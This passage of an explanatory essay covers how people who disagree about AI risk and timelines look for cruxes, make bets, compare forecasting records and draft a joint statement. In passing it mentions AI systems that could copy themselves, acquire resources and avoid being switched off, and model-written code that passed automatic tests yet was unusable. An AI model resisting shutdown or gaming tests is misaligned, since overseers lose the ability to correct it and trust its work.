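| AI doesn't | 65% | 15.7% | 0.1887 |

Once she learns the answer, her uncertainty will average 0.35 × 0.2575 + 0.65 × 0.1887, or about 0.2128. The value of information is the reduction from 0.2173, which is 0.0045. Knowing the outcome with certainty would remove all 0.2173, so this crux is worth about 2% as much as perfect information.

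That was a good crux by the study's standards. The best crux for the concerned group as a whole had a median score of 2.4% of the maximum, and the best one for the sceptics had 1.2%. Each person's own best crux scored higher, with a median of about 5% in the concerned group and 10% among the sceptics.

The crux that Ana and Ben found earlier, about month-long software projects, would score far higher on the same scale, removing about 21% of Ana's uncertainty about AGI by 2031 and 45% of Ben's. This is partly because the example is imaginary, and partly because it uses evidence from 2028 to answer a question about 2031, while the participants were trying to learn about the whole century from its first three decades.

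Six questions scored zero for the median person in both groups. They included whether the US economy would grow by at least 4% a year until 2030, and whether AI would write academic articles and best-selling apps by itself. People often argue about such things as if the answers would decide who is right about AI. But some questions may have scored poorly because of their wording. Both groups cared whether AI systems with different goals would all tend to seek resources and avoid shutdown, but a question about published demonstrations of this tendency scored zero. One participant thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce, and another said everything depended on who judged them.

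### Would the best crux bring them together?

A crux can be informative for two people without bringing them closer, so the researchers also calculated how much each answer would shrink or widen the gap between every sceptic and every concerned participant. The best question for this purpose was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. The median pair on this question had the aliases Blake and Yael:

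| | Blake (sceptical) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If the evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |
| Chance that they will find them | 15% | 31.5% | |

Combining the estimates in the last row gives about a 22% chance that the evaluators will find these abilities. The expected gap in 2030 is therefore 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points, about one point less than now. Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic scale and get a reduction of 1.2 points, about 5% of the gap.

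Blake's view would hardly change whatever the evaluators found. If they found no dangerous abilities, Yael would become less worried and move closer to Blake. If they did find some, the gap between Blake and Yael would grow by more than seven points.

Other answers would push the groups apart on average. The most divisive question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. If they did, the concerned group would change its forecasts a lot, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered wouldn't change theirs at all. Both groups thought the researchers probably wouldn't become so much less worried, so the most likely result was that the concerned group would grow slightly more worried and the sceptics' forecasts would stay the same.

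There is a mathematical reason not to expect the sceptics to move much. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it above 1%. Still, people who disagree a lot can have a single crux that would resolve most of their disagreement. In an example in the Forecasting Research Institute's report, one person gives extinction a 1% chance and another gives it 40%, but they agree almost exactly about what very fast economic growth by 2030 would mean. They disagree only about whether it will happen, so nearly all of their disagreement will disappear in 2030. The Institute suggests that people who disagree a lot probably have no such crux, or they would already disagree less, but its own example shows that this doesn't follow. Unlike the two people in the example, the participants disagreed about what most of the evidence would mean as well as about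 what would happen.

The two sides may also sometimes picture different events. If they are asked to imagine that an AI resists being shut down, a worried person may think of a system fighting off a government, while a sceptic may think of a minor incident that only just meets the wording. Each then reacts sensibly, but to a different event. This is another referential gap, and it can remain even when the question is carefully worded.

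### What the study found about timelines

The 22 participants were forecasting catastrophe, but timelines were one of their main disagreements. How much they disagreed depended heavily on the milestone. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But when asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining what happens in the future, the median sceptic said 2450 and the median concerned participant said 2045.

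The two groups agreed about 2100 but may have disagreed about earlier dates, and they did disagree about growth. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the median sceptic gave it 2%. Every sceptic gave a lower estimate than anyone in the concerned group.

The 405-year gap also reflects disagreement about how soon AI will take over people's work, not only how fast it will improve. Sceptics argued that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that new technology takes time to adopt. Their median estimate of the chance that people would build powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely was 20%, compared with 4% in the concerned group. The concerned participants replied that AI could act through people or computer networks without needing robots,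 and that human-level AI would speed up further research. Kokotajlo and Narayanan argued over similar points two years later.

At the suggestion of a participant, the researchers also asked about bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These included extinction, but also the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being:

| When AI causes one of these outcomes | Sceptical median | Concerned median |
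|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 70% | 60% |

(The sceptical column adds up to more than 100% because each figure is the median of a separate set of answers.)

On this question, the two groups disagreed much more about when AI would do serious harm than about whether it would. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore think that different long-term expectations explain much of the original disagreement. But the comparison makes the groups look more alike than they are, because it includes less extreme outcomes as well as a longer period. Even for the period before 2100, the sceptics put the probability of this wider set of disasters at 7.6%, many times their estimate for existential catastrophe.

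Agreeing on a timeline wouldn't necessarily have brought them closer on risk. Ten of the 22 thought that growth above 15% by 2070 would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely, and four expected no difference. Some saw such growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, while others thought it would show that people had learned to control powerful AI well enough to profit from it. Both views had supporters in each group.

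Disagreements about timelines themselves may be easier to narrow. In METR's 2025 study of AI acceleration, experts and superforecasters gave similar estimates when they assumed AI could beat human researchers at month-long projects. The question was about the next few years, and the evidence was closely related to it.

### Whom to trust, and which arguments

Rosenberg and colleagues traced much of the remaining disagreement to wider views about the world. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the thought that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as humans did. They were also readier to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics wanted to see AI do something dangerous first.

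A preference for one kind of argument works much like a prior, because it determines how much a new argument can move someone. But commenters on the Institute's summary weren't sure that the two groups differed in this way on every topic. One pointed out that the concerned group might trust long arguments only when they were about AI, which would look more like special pleading. Another thought the difference came from the positions themselves, because someone who expects the future to resemble the past can cite the past as evidence, while someone who predicts a break with it has to offer a theory.

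The commenter who had raised special pleading said that if an argument fails to persuade a group of intelligent people with good forecasting records, that failure is strong evidence against it. The concerned group could answer that its own failure to be reassured is evidence too. In Aumann's model both sides would take such evidence fully into account, but the participants didn't. For each group, the most informative crux was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median sceptic wouldn't update at all if the alignment researchers became less worried. The concerned participants would give some weight to superforecasters becoming more worried, but much more to a change in the researchers' views.

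This could be reasonable, if each group has good grounds for thinking its own experts are better, or it could be conformity. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants expected people they trusted to change their minds only for good reasons, but they don't claim to have separated the two explanations. They also leave open how much of the disagreement comes from arguments, rather than from worldviews that people can't easily put into words or motives unrelated to evidence.

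### What a small study can't separate

With eleven people on each side, one or two unusual answers can change a median, so the ranking of most of the cruxes could easily be due to chance. The participants also weren't typical, because the researchers picked people who disagreed strongly and seemed likely to cooperate. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of the concerned participants. People with middling views, who might have had better cruxes, didn't take part.

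The researchers asked about one crux at a time, so the 5% figure doesn't show how far apart the groups will be in 2030, when they will know the answers to nearly all the questions. Several surprises in the same direction might move people much more than any single one. But the effects can't simply be added up, because the answers are probably correlated. For example, an AI that can write better AI is also more likely to be able to copy itself.

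The study also had no control group. If another 22 people had made the same forecasts two months apart without discussing them, the researchers could have seen how much of the concerned group's fall from 25% to 20% was due to the news. The discussion might have had no effect, or an effect that the news hid.

Finally, every participant had access to both the forum and the calls. The combination didn't produce agreement, but we can't tell from the study whether the calls improved understanding more than the writing did. We also can't tell whether the moderators made a difference, because the few calls without one were too few for a comparison. The Institute would like to know whether a smaller group would get further if its members worked together for longer and met in person.

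## Do bets and agreed tests settle what argument does not?

Most of the cruxes in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study will have answers by 2030. Other people have set similar tests for themselves or each other, sometimes for money, and several have already produced results. To bet, two people have to agree on exactly what would count, and on a fixed date one of them has to admit to being wrong. This has led to some unusually clear concessions, but it has been less useful for working out who is right about AGI.

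### The mathematics medal

In November 2021, while Christiano and Yudkowsky were arguing about how suddenly AI would improve, they forecast whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, a post from early 2022, gives the terms. Developers had to build the AI before the 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025 contest, and it had to reach that year's gold standard under the time limits and most other rules of the IMO Grand Challenge, a goal that researchers had already set for AI. Christiano gave this 8% and Yudkowsky 16%, and they staked only their reputations as forecasters.

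Agreeing on terms led Christiano to revise his forecast and Yudkowsky to clarify his. Christiano wrote on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he had started below 4%, then raised his estimate after looking at real problems and the scores needed for a medal. Yudkowsky noticed that the Grand Challenge required the AI to be open source. He thought this requirement was foolish and could make his forecast fail even if an AI had the ability, so he said he was forecasting only technical ability.

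The terms said "before the IMO", while Yudkowsky had spoken of the end of 2025. They still left it unclear how to decide whether an AI had existed before the contest if a company announced its result some time afterwards. Christiano said that a long delay would make him more doubtful, since the developers might have adjusted the system after seeing the problems.

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google both reported gold-level scores. One reader thought OpenAI's announcement didn't yet meet the terms, but the market later resolved to yes and Christiano confirmed it.

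### What the result was worth

An onlooker can work out how far to move by dividing the probability that one side gave to what happened by the probability that the other side gave it. This is the likelihood ratio. Suppose the onlooker started out thinking that Yudkowsky and Christiano were equally likely to have the better picture of AI:

| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Likelihood ratio | Onlooker's confidence in Yudkowsky's picture |
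|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI wins gold | 16% | 8% | 2 to 1 for Yudkowsky | Rises from 50% to 67% |
| No AI does | 84% | 92% | 1.1 to 1 for Christiano | Falls from 50% to 48% |

The gold medal earned Yudkowsky much more credit than its absence would have earned Christiano, because both men had expected no gold medal. Christiano called the doubling one "bit" of credit for Yudkowsky, and would himself have received about an eighth of a bit if there had been no gold. It would take four independent results like this to reach odds of 16 to 1. Christiano wished they had more bets.

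Even a factor of two may be too high. One commenter on Christiano's post suggested something nearer 1.05, because neither man had put much work into the question, and Christiano mostly agreed. Another commenter had forecast 30%, which they described as "just an intuition". By the same arithmetic, that person beat Yudkowsky by 1.9 to 1, almost as much as Yudkowsky beat Christiano, but few people would conclude that the commenter understands AI better than both of them.

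Christiano had also written down how he would react to a gold medal. It might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a very sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. Each change roughly doubles the odds. He said he would move somewhat less if the AI couldn't solve the hardest problems. OpenAI's model solved five of the six problems but not problem 6, which is usually the hardest.

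He also said that theorem proving had attracted little investment, so a surprise there would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, which was much of what they had been arguing about. After the market resolved, one reader had lost track of which underlying views the bet was meant to distinguish.

A former IMO silver medallist had pointed out another weakness in advance. The 2015 contest included several problems that suited special-purpose programs, so a collection of such programs might have won gold with little general ability. A language model won gold instead, which is stronger evidence about general AI, but both results would have counted the same under the terms.

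### An offer with seven milestones

In April 2022, a forum post put the chance above 30% that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of these things would happen by a set date:

- An AI scores over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.
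- An AI scores over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator.
- An AI solves over 80% of the competition-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS.
- An AI wins gold at the IMO.
- A company trains one model with hardware worth $1 billion, or with more than 10^30 operations.
- A robot reliably washes dishes and puts them away at close to human speed.
- A Tesla drives itself with fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

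The rules were very detailed. Tesla's figures had to include mistakes that a human driver had stepped in to prevent. If the two sides disagreed about the robot, Barnett and Besiroglu would email the first author of the relevant paper and ask.

Barnett and Besiroglu offered even odds on whether their milestones would be met by the start of 2026. For the start of 2030, the other side had to risk $3,000 to win $1,000, which makes sense only for someone at least 75% sure of winning. A reader objected that the original post had claimed only about 30%, so its author could consistently refuse the bet. They replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who thought AGI might be close should find them much more likely than that. The reader agreed that they were more likely, but thought 30% to 70% was a big jump.

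The original poster soon retracted the post as unconstructive and praised the offer as a model of specific dialogue. Two people took the bet. Barnett said in November 2022 that he would probably lose, and conceded in March 2023. Besiroglu conceded that December. Both paid years before the deadline. One winner accepted on condition that he could return the money if the world turned out better than expected.

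Barnett conceded the bet even though he doubted that GPT-4 had met its terms. GPT-4 had averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but the bet required over 80% on each of the benchmark's 57 subjects. He thought that winning on a technicality wouldn't be very interesting.

He also changed his view of timelines, but he did so months before he reviewed the bet in detail, so the bet may have reflected the change more than it caused it. In that review, he decided that the milestones had been poor choices even for someone with medium or long timelines. For example, guessing alone scores 25% on MMLU, and the trend was already heading past 80%.

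After AI won gold at the IMO, it had met all the benchmark and mathematics conditions, but not yet the robot or Tesla conditions. If Barnett and Besiroglu had chosen mostly physical tasks, they might have won with the same beliefs about AGI. Barnett had always seen a large gap between doing well on benchmarks and reshaping the economy, and none of the conditions measured that gap.

### Experiments without engineers

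Kokotajlo and Erdil found a better test over dinner, soon after their 2023 written dialogue with Cotra. Kokotajlo is a philosopher who doesn't code, but he has many ideas for machine learning experiments. The test is whether he can carry out most of them by designing the experiments and interpreting the results while AI assistants, instead of human engineers, write and debug the code. Kokotajlo thought this would probably be possible within four years, while Erdil thought it would probably take more than fifteen. If it happens within four years, Erdil will move towards Kokotajlo's view. Otherwise, Kokotajlo will move towards Erdil's.

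This separates their views much better than the IMO did. They didn't give percentages, but suppose Kokotajlo meant 70% within four years and Erdil would have said 20%. Success would favour Kokotajlo by 3.5 to 1, and failure would favour Erdil by about 2.7 to 1, so an onlooker would learn something either way.

The four years end in late 2027, and the two don't seem to have declared a result. The signs favour Kokotajlo. In February 2026, Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quoted a researcher who used to test new ideas by clumsily putting something together or asking a student. The researcher now gets a first answer from Claude Code and "a few days of GPU time". Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a similar change in software engineering.

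But that researcher could already build a rough experiment alone, while Kokotajlo has to rely on the AI to notice when the code runs without errors but measures the wrong thing. Also, only he can say whether "most" of his ideas have become feasible, since nobody else has the list.

### Did the sceptics' conditions come true?

Wyeth's test was whether AI could succeed at realistic software tasks of 8 to 16 hours, and he had said that competent agency would bring him to at least 75% confidence in short timelines. He also bet Kokotajlo that METR's "time horizon" would level off before 8 hours. An AI's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the AI completes half the time.

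*I underestimated AI capabilities again* estimates a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in early 2026. Its author had expected about 24 hours by the end of the year, so the model reached half of that within the first few months. *METR's 14h 50% horizon impacts the economy more than ASI* gives a slightly higher estimate of 14 hours. Wyeth has since written "guess I was wrong" and said he would probably lose the bet.

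Whether AI met his other condition depends on how "realistic" is interpreted. METR's tasks are tidier than most real work, and METR had too few long tasks to measure horizons beyond 8 hours well. One commenter dismissed the 14-hour figure as noise. In an earlier METR check, reviewers looked at four code changes written by an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All four had passed their automatic tests, but the reviewers found none good enough to use.

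Newer models do far better, at least when success is easy to check. The Redwood Research post predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would complete half of such tasks even when they would take a person years, but that 90% reliability would extend only to tasks that take hours or days. So AI seems to have met Wyeth's condition comfortably for work that a computer can check, but less clearly for messy projects where the client keeps changing the request. It isn't clear whether Wyeth moved to 75%, since his concession was about the plateau.

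Benson-Tilsen's list of things that language models probably wouldn't do in the next few years has held up unevenly:

| Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Come up with many concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as their own | Unclear. AI has solved famous open problems, but someone can solve a problem without inventing a concept |
| Do insightful science on its own | Probably failed if a major proof counts as science, though people usually still choose the problem |
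| Match existing models after training on 300 times less data | Apparently still holds |

He later thought he should have said 1,000 or 3,000 times less data. He meant a model trained on ten times as many books as a well-read person reads by age 40. Someone who reads a 100,000-word book every week for thirty years reads about 156 million words. Ten times that is under 1.6 billion words, while large models are trained on trillions.

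Benson-Tilsen also named developments that wouldn't surprise him much, including working self-driving cars, some useful robots, and AI taking over jobs like managing a few vending machines. This helps as much as the list does, because nobody can later present a self-driving car as a refutation. But "the next few years" has no end date, and he had already said that benchmarks are a poor way to test what he cares about. He was still defending long timelines in his debate with Shapira in November 2025, before most of the mathematical results.

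### Which camp forecast AI progress better?

One bet can turn on luck, so a set of forecasts by many people should tell us more. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had answers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, both groups turn out to have underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

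| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Likelihood ratio for the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| AI's score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the IMO by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

The four results aren't independent, because language models improved faster than almost anyone expected, which raised all four scores together. If we count them as one surprise and compare the average probabilities (24.6% and 9.7%), the ratio is about 2.5 to 1 in favour of the experts, who were also more worried about AI. Multiplying the four ratios as if the results were independent would give about 65 to 1.

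The experts did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both were typically less accurate than a formula that predicted no change.

The Forecasting Research Institute also found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100, so short-run accuracy is almost no help in deciding whom to trust about AI catastrophe. The four AI results do give some reason to prefer the experts on the narrower question of the speed of AI progress.

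Forecasters did better when they looked only a year ahead and had already seen the surprises of 2023 and 2024. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best AI scored 40.7%. The median for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 points too low.

One of the tournament's remaining questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Experts gave this 9% and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1.

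### Why people seldom bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on the IMO only after failing to find anything closer to their dispute. In a transcribed discussion, they and Cotra tried to work out why. Cotra pointed out that Christiano had offered to bet on any quantity Yudkowsky chose, and Yudkowsky answered that they first needed to disagree about one. Each thought his own view fitted the ordinary world, so each would predict that the recent trend would continue. Yudkowsky imagined Christiano betting on a trend and himself objecting that it was the trend his own view predicted.

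Cotra suggested betting on how many of a chosen set of benchmarks would beat their trends. Yudkowsky liked the principle but doubted that they could agree on what counted as a break from trend. He also expected measurable trends to continue for a while, because developers aim at whatever people measure. Cotra then proposed looking for cases where Christiano disagreed with superforecasters and Yudkowsky sided with them. Yudkowsky found this idea more interesting.

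Their larger differences were hard to bet on because they concerned events too close to the end of the world. Yudkowsky thought Christiano's view made it more likely than his own did that the world economy would double within four years before any catastrophe. Christiano was happy to bet on this, but he could find no satisfying way for Yudkowsky to collect, because Yudkowsky would win only when the world was about to end.

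Payment is a problem even when the terms are clear, because someone who expects AGI soon may also expect that money will be worth much less afterwards, or that they won't be alive to spend it. One solution is for the sceptic to pay first, as the economist Bryan Caplan did in a bet with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky has to repay him with winnings if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030.

Kokotajlo explained why this doesn't appeal to him much either. Suppose a sceptic gives him $10,000 now and he owes $20,000 in four years unless AGI has arrived. If he borrowed the same sum from a bank at 7%, he would owe about $13,100 by then. He cares mainly about money in the futures without AGI, and in those the bank loan is cheaper. Vasco Grilo, who had been offering him bets, made similar calculations and agreed. Kokotajlo had already made several bets, worth about $1,000 in total, to show that he was serious,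 but he didn't think they were financially rational.

Not everyone can borrow so cheaply. In the discussion under *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, one participant could borrow only against cryptocurrency, at around 10% interest. A critic thought that someone worried about AI would do better to donate a sum to a campaign now than to lock up twice as much to receive that sum from a bet. Turning down a bet is therefore weak evidence that someone with short timelines doesn't believe what they say.

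People can avoid the money problem by publishing probabilities, as Christiano and Yudkowsky did. But without a payment to make, the loser can more easily decide afterwards that the test didn't mean much. Christiano made that harder by writing down in advance what his new estimates would be. Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed on who would have to update but not by how much, so in late 2027 the loser could move his median by a year and still keep his word.

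## Can opponents write down together what they agree on?

Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find a bet partly because they expected much the same things in the near future. Members of two other camps had the same trouble in July 2025, at a workshop hosted by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote "AI as Normal Technology", and the machine learning researcher Nicholas Carlini spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

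Carlini got people from both camps to write down what they agreed on. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, lists eleven points that all six authors accepted. Larsen, Kokotajlo and Lifland had worked on *AI 2027*, and the other three were Kapoor, Narayanan and Carlini.

### The essays that came first

Kokotajlo and colleagues published their scenario on 3 April 2025. The Knight First Amendment Institute published Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, twelve days later. The timing was a coincidence, but readers soon treated the two as opposite ends of a scale. Kapoor debated Kokotajlo and Lifland, and Narayanan had his spoken debate with Kokotajlo.

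That summer, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputed six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims. The group called its biggest disagreement "paradigmatic". It expected AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to become so capable that arguments about what AI can't do would no longer matter.

One of the six disputes was about what limits the speed of AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out that self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because mistakes on real roads are dangerous, so developers could expand their testing only slowly. The AI Futures Project replied that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, and that an AI wouldn't need decades of data if it could learn as much from each hour on the road.

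Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, declined to answer point by point. They thought Scott Alexander, one of the reply's writers, had mostly talked past them, and that they would probably talk past him too. In their view, each camp has a worldview whose assumptions, vocabulary and ways of reading evidence support one another. Someone who interprets a single statement from the other worldview using their own assumptions will think their opponent is clueless.

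Their best example concerned predicting events such as elections. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that AI won't predict such events much better than trained people. The AI Futures Project answered that humans faced no evolutionary pressure to become the best possible forecasters. But Narayanan and Kapoor don't think biology sets the limit. They count people's tools, including AI, as part of human ability, so better AI would often improve the human side of the comparison too.

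The two sides were closer on forecasting than their essays suggest. The AI Futures Project had noticed that Narayanan and Kapoor's claim was about teams with tools, and conceded that there might not be much room for improvement in forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that better data and training would keep making forecasts more accurate. The two sides still disagreed about whether AI would clearly beat people who were using AI themselves, but this was not easy to see from two long essays.

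They also disagreed about the present. To show how fast AI was spreading, the AI Futures Project cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor cited an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two surveys probably counted different things as use, and either one alone would give a reader a very different idea of how quickly medicine was changing.

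Narayanan and Kapoor said they would rather have moderated conversations, which they had done eight to ten times in the past year. They found it much easier to understand people live, and easier to ask stupid questions when they knew someone would edit the conversation before publication. They also said they were working on a joint statement with the *AI 2027* team.

### What the six authors accepted

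Carlini wrote the first draft from conversations with the others at the Curve, CSET and elsewhere. The others then rewrote it several times, until they were satisfied that it represented their views. They noted that different uses of "strong AGI" had caused "substantial confusion", so they defined it as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything humans can, but faster and more cheaply.

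These are the main points:

| Subject | What all six accepted | What they still disputed |
|---|---|---|
| AI before strong AGI | It is a normal technology that spreads gradually, while people move to tasks it can't do | Whether it might stop being normal somewhat earlier |
| Strong AGI within ten years | The world would not be normal | Whether this will happen |
| Benchmarks | AI will match experts on most existing ones within a few years | How much this says about doing real jobs |
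| Everyday tasks | In 2029 AI may still fail at simple things like booking a flight | Whether the flaws will last less than ten years or much longer |
| Alignment | It is unsolved, and people should treat every AI as possibly misaligned | Whether other controls would be enough for strong AGI |
| AI that improves itself | Rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous | Whether self-improvement would be rapid |

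They also agreed that current AI should not control critical systems, and that independent auditors should check advanced models during and after training. They wanted stronger protection for whistleblowers, legal protection for outside safety researchers, and governments with enough expertise to follow what AI companies are doing. They thought the spread of AI through the economy was generally good.

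The riskiest prediction was that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. The *AI 2027* side agreed to this "only barely". Kokotajlo's median estimate for its arrival was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035.

### Why one text might succeed where replies had not

In an exchange of essays, each side can ignore a point or answer a version of it that the other side never meant. With a joint text, an author who doesn't understand a sentence has to ask about it or refuse to sign. Nobody has to defend an earlier reply, and there is nothing to win. The authors can also stop where they disagree and describe both views, so readers get a description of each camp that its opponents have accepted. Agreeing on these descriptions is less demanding than passing an Ideological Turing Test, since each camp could write its own.

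The joint article did make Narayanan and Kapoor's timeline clearer than the essays had. In the summer, the AI Futures Project complained that it couldn't get them to commit to one. The pair had compared the present to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when nobody could have predicted electricity, so the group guessed that they expected a delay of 50 to 100 years. In the joint article, Narayanan and Kapoor said they expected humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. Their opponents can learn much more from this than from the analogy, though it isn't a probability distribution.

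It is hard to say how much of this was due to the format. The authors had already debated one another and met in person, and Carlini built his draft on those conversations, so they may have reached most of their understanding by talking and then recorded it in writing. The published text doesn't show which sentences they argued over or which claims they had to drop.

### Did they choose the easy claims?

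A text that everyone must approve tends to leave out the issues people care about but can't agree on, as the policy section shows. The AI Futures Project's reply had already listed transparency requirements and whistleblower protections among the policies both camps supported, and described Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies". The list left out the harder questions. Narayanan and Kapoor had urged governments to reject nonproliferation, meaning attempts to limit who can have powerful AI. The AI Futures Project thought that some trade-offs between safety and other goals were inevitable, and that people would have to weigh them knowing that AI might be the greatest challenge humanity has ever faced.

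Agreeing to some of the predictions also commits people to less than it seems to. Ana, who gives AGI by 2036 a 45% chance, and someone who gives it 0.1% could both agree that the arrival of strong AGI within ten years would make the world abnormal. Narayanan and Kapoor clearly conceded that their own view would have failed or stopped being useful in such a world, but they could do so without thinking that world any more likely.

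The word "possible" can hide just as much disagreement. In the heading on benchmarks, the authors say that most will "likely" saturate soon, meaning that AI will do as well as expert humans. But when they name particular tests and a date of 2027 or 2028, they say only that this is possible, which might mean a 20% chance to one author and a 90% chance to another.

Even the definition of strong AGI left a disagreement unresolved. Narayanan and Kapoor think that whether a system is strong AGI depends on its environment as well as its design, so developers can't build it in a laboratory just by making models bigger. They expect it to need a long process of learning from the real world. *AI 2027* treats current developments as signs that strong AGI is coming. If a company announced a model that matched top humans on every test, the two sides might well disagree about whether it was strong AGI.

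However, the 2029 prediction was specific and hard to agree on. The camps could agree on it partly because one of them had changed its forecast before signing. Kokotajlo couldn't have signed it in April 2025, when his median was 2028. He, Lifland and Larsen had since moved their forecasts later, which they attributed to events and improvements to their model. Those improvements may be partly due to titotal's written critique.

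The authors could have answered much of the objection by publishing each author's probability for each claim. Readers would then have seen which claims everyone firmly believed and which ones some authors barely accepted.

### Common ground without a middle ground

Two months before the joint article, Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that a middle ground between the two worldviews was surprisingly hard to find. The two explain cause and effect differently, and someone who combines parts of both may end up with "an internally inconsistent hodgepodge". If their own account was wrong, they expected it to be wrong wholesale rather than slightly.

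The joint article doesn't contradict this. A middle ground would be a third theory of how AI will affect society, but the article lists predictions that follow from both existing theories. Two people can expect the same world in 2028 for different reasons and still disagree completely about 2040.

But Narayanan and Kapoor probably exaggerated the difficulty of mixing the two. In the same guide, they said that their arguments about the economy and about safety hardly overlap, so a person can consistently accept one and not the other. Someone could take a position between the two camps, agreeing with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI will spread slowly but sharing the AI Futures Project's fear that people won't be able to control it.

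### Where the two camps went next

The *AI 2027* authors' forecasts have since moved much earlier. The milestones changed too, so the rows in this table are not all comparable:

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| Start of 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
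| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The forecasters gave reasons for each change in 2026. In April, the AI Futures Project cited new models and METR's measurements. Kokotajlo had estimated that the length of coding tasks AI can handle was doubling every 5.5 months, and he revised this to every four months.

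By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had a new method based on how much AI speeds up programmers (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, a gain of 1 over working without it. He thought this gain was doubling every five months and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a twenty-fold speed-up, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. His overall median was six months earlier than that.

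They also checked their scenario against events. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July, and the August update put it at 70–90%.

METR's report on Anthropic then had a much larger effect than any of this. Within three months, Lifland went from expecting an Automated Coder in 2030 to expecting the more advanced Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

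In the joint article, the *AI 2027* authors barely agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. A year later, Lifland and colleagues made a new forecast that is hard to reconcile with that claim. Barring a deliberate slowdown, they gave a 35–65% chance that something close to strong AGI, as the joint article defined it, would arrive before 2028. The chance of it arriving before 2029 would be higher, so at least some of the *AI 2027* authors could probably no longer sign the claim.

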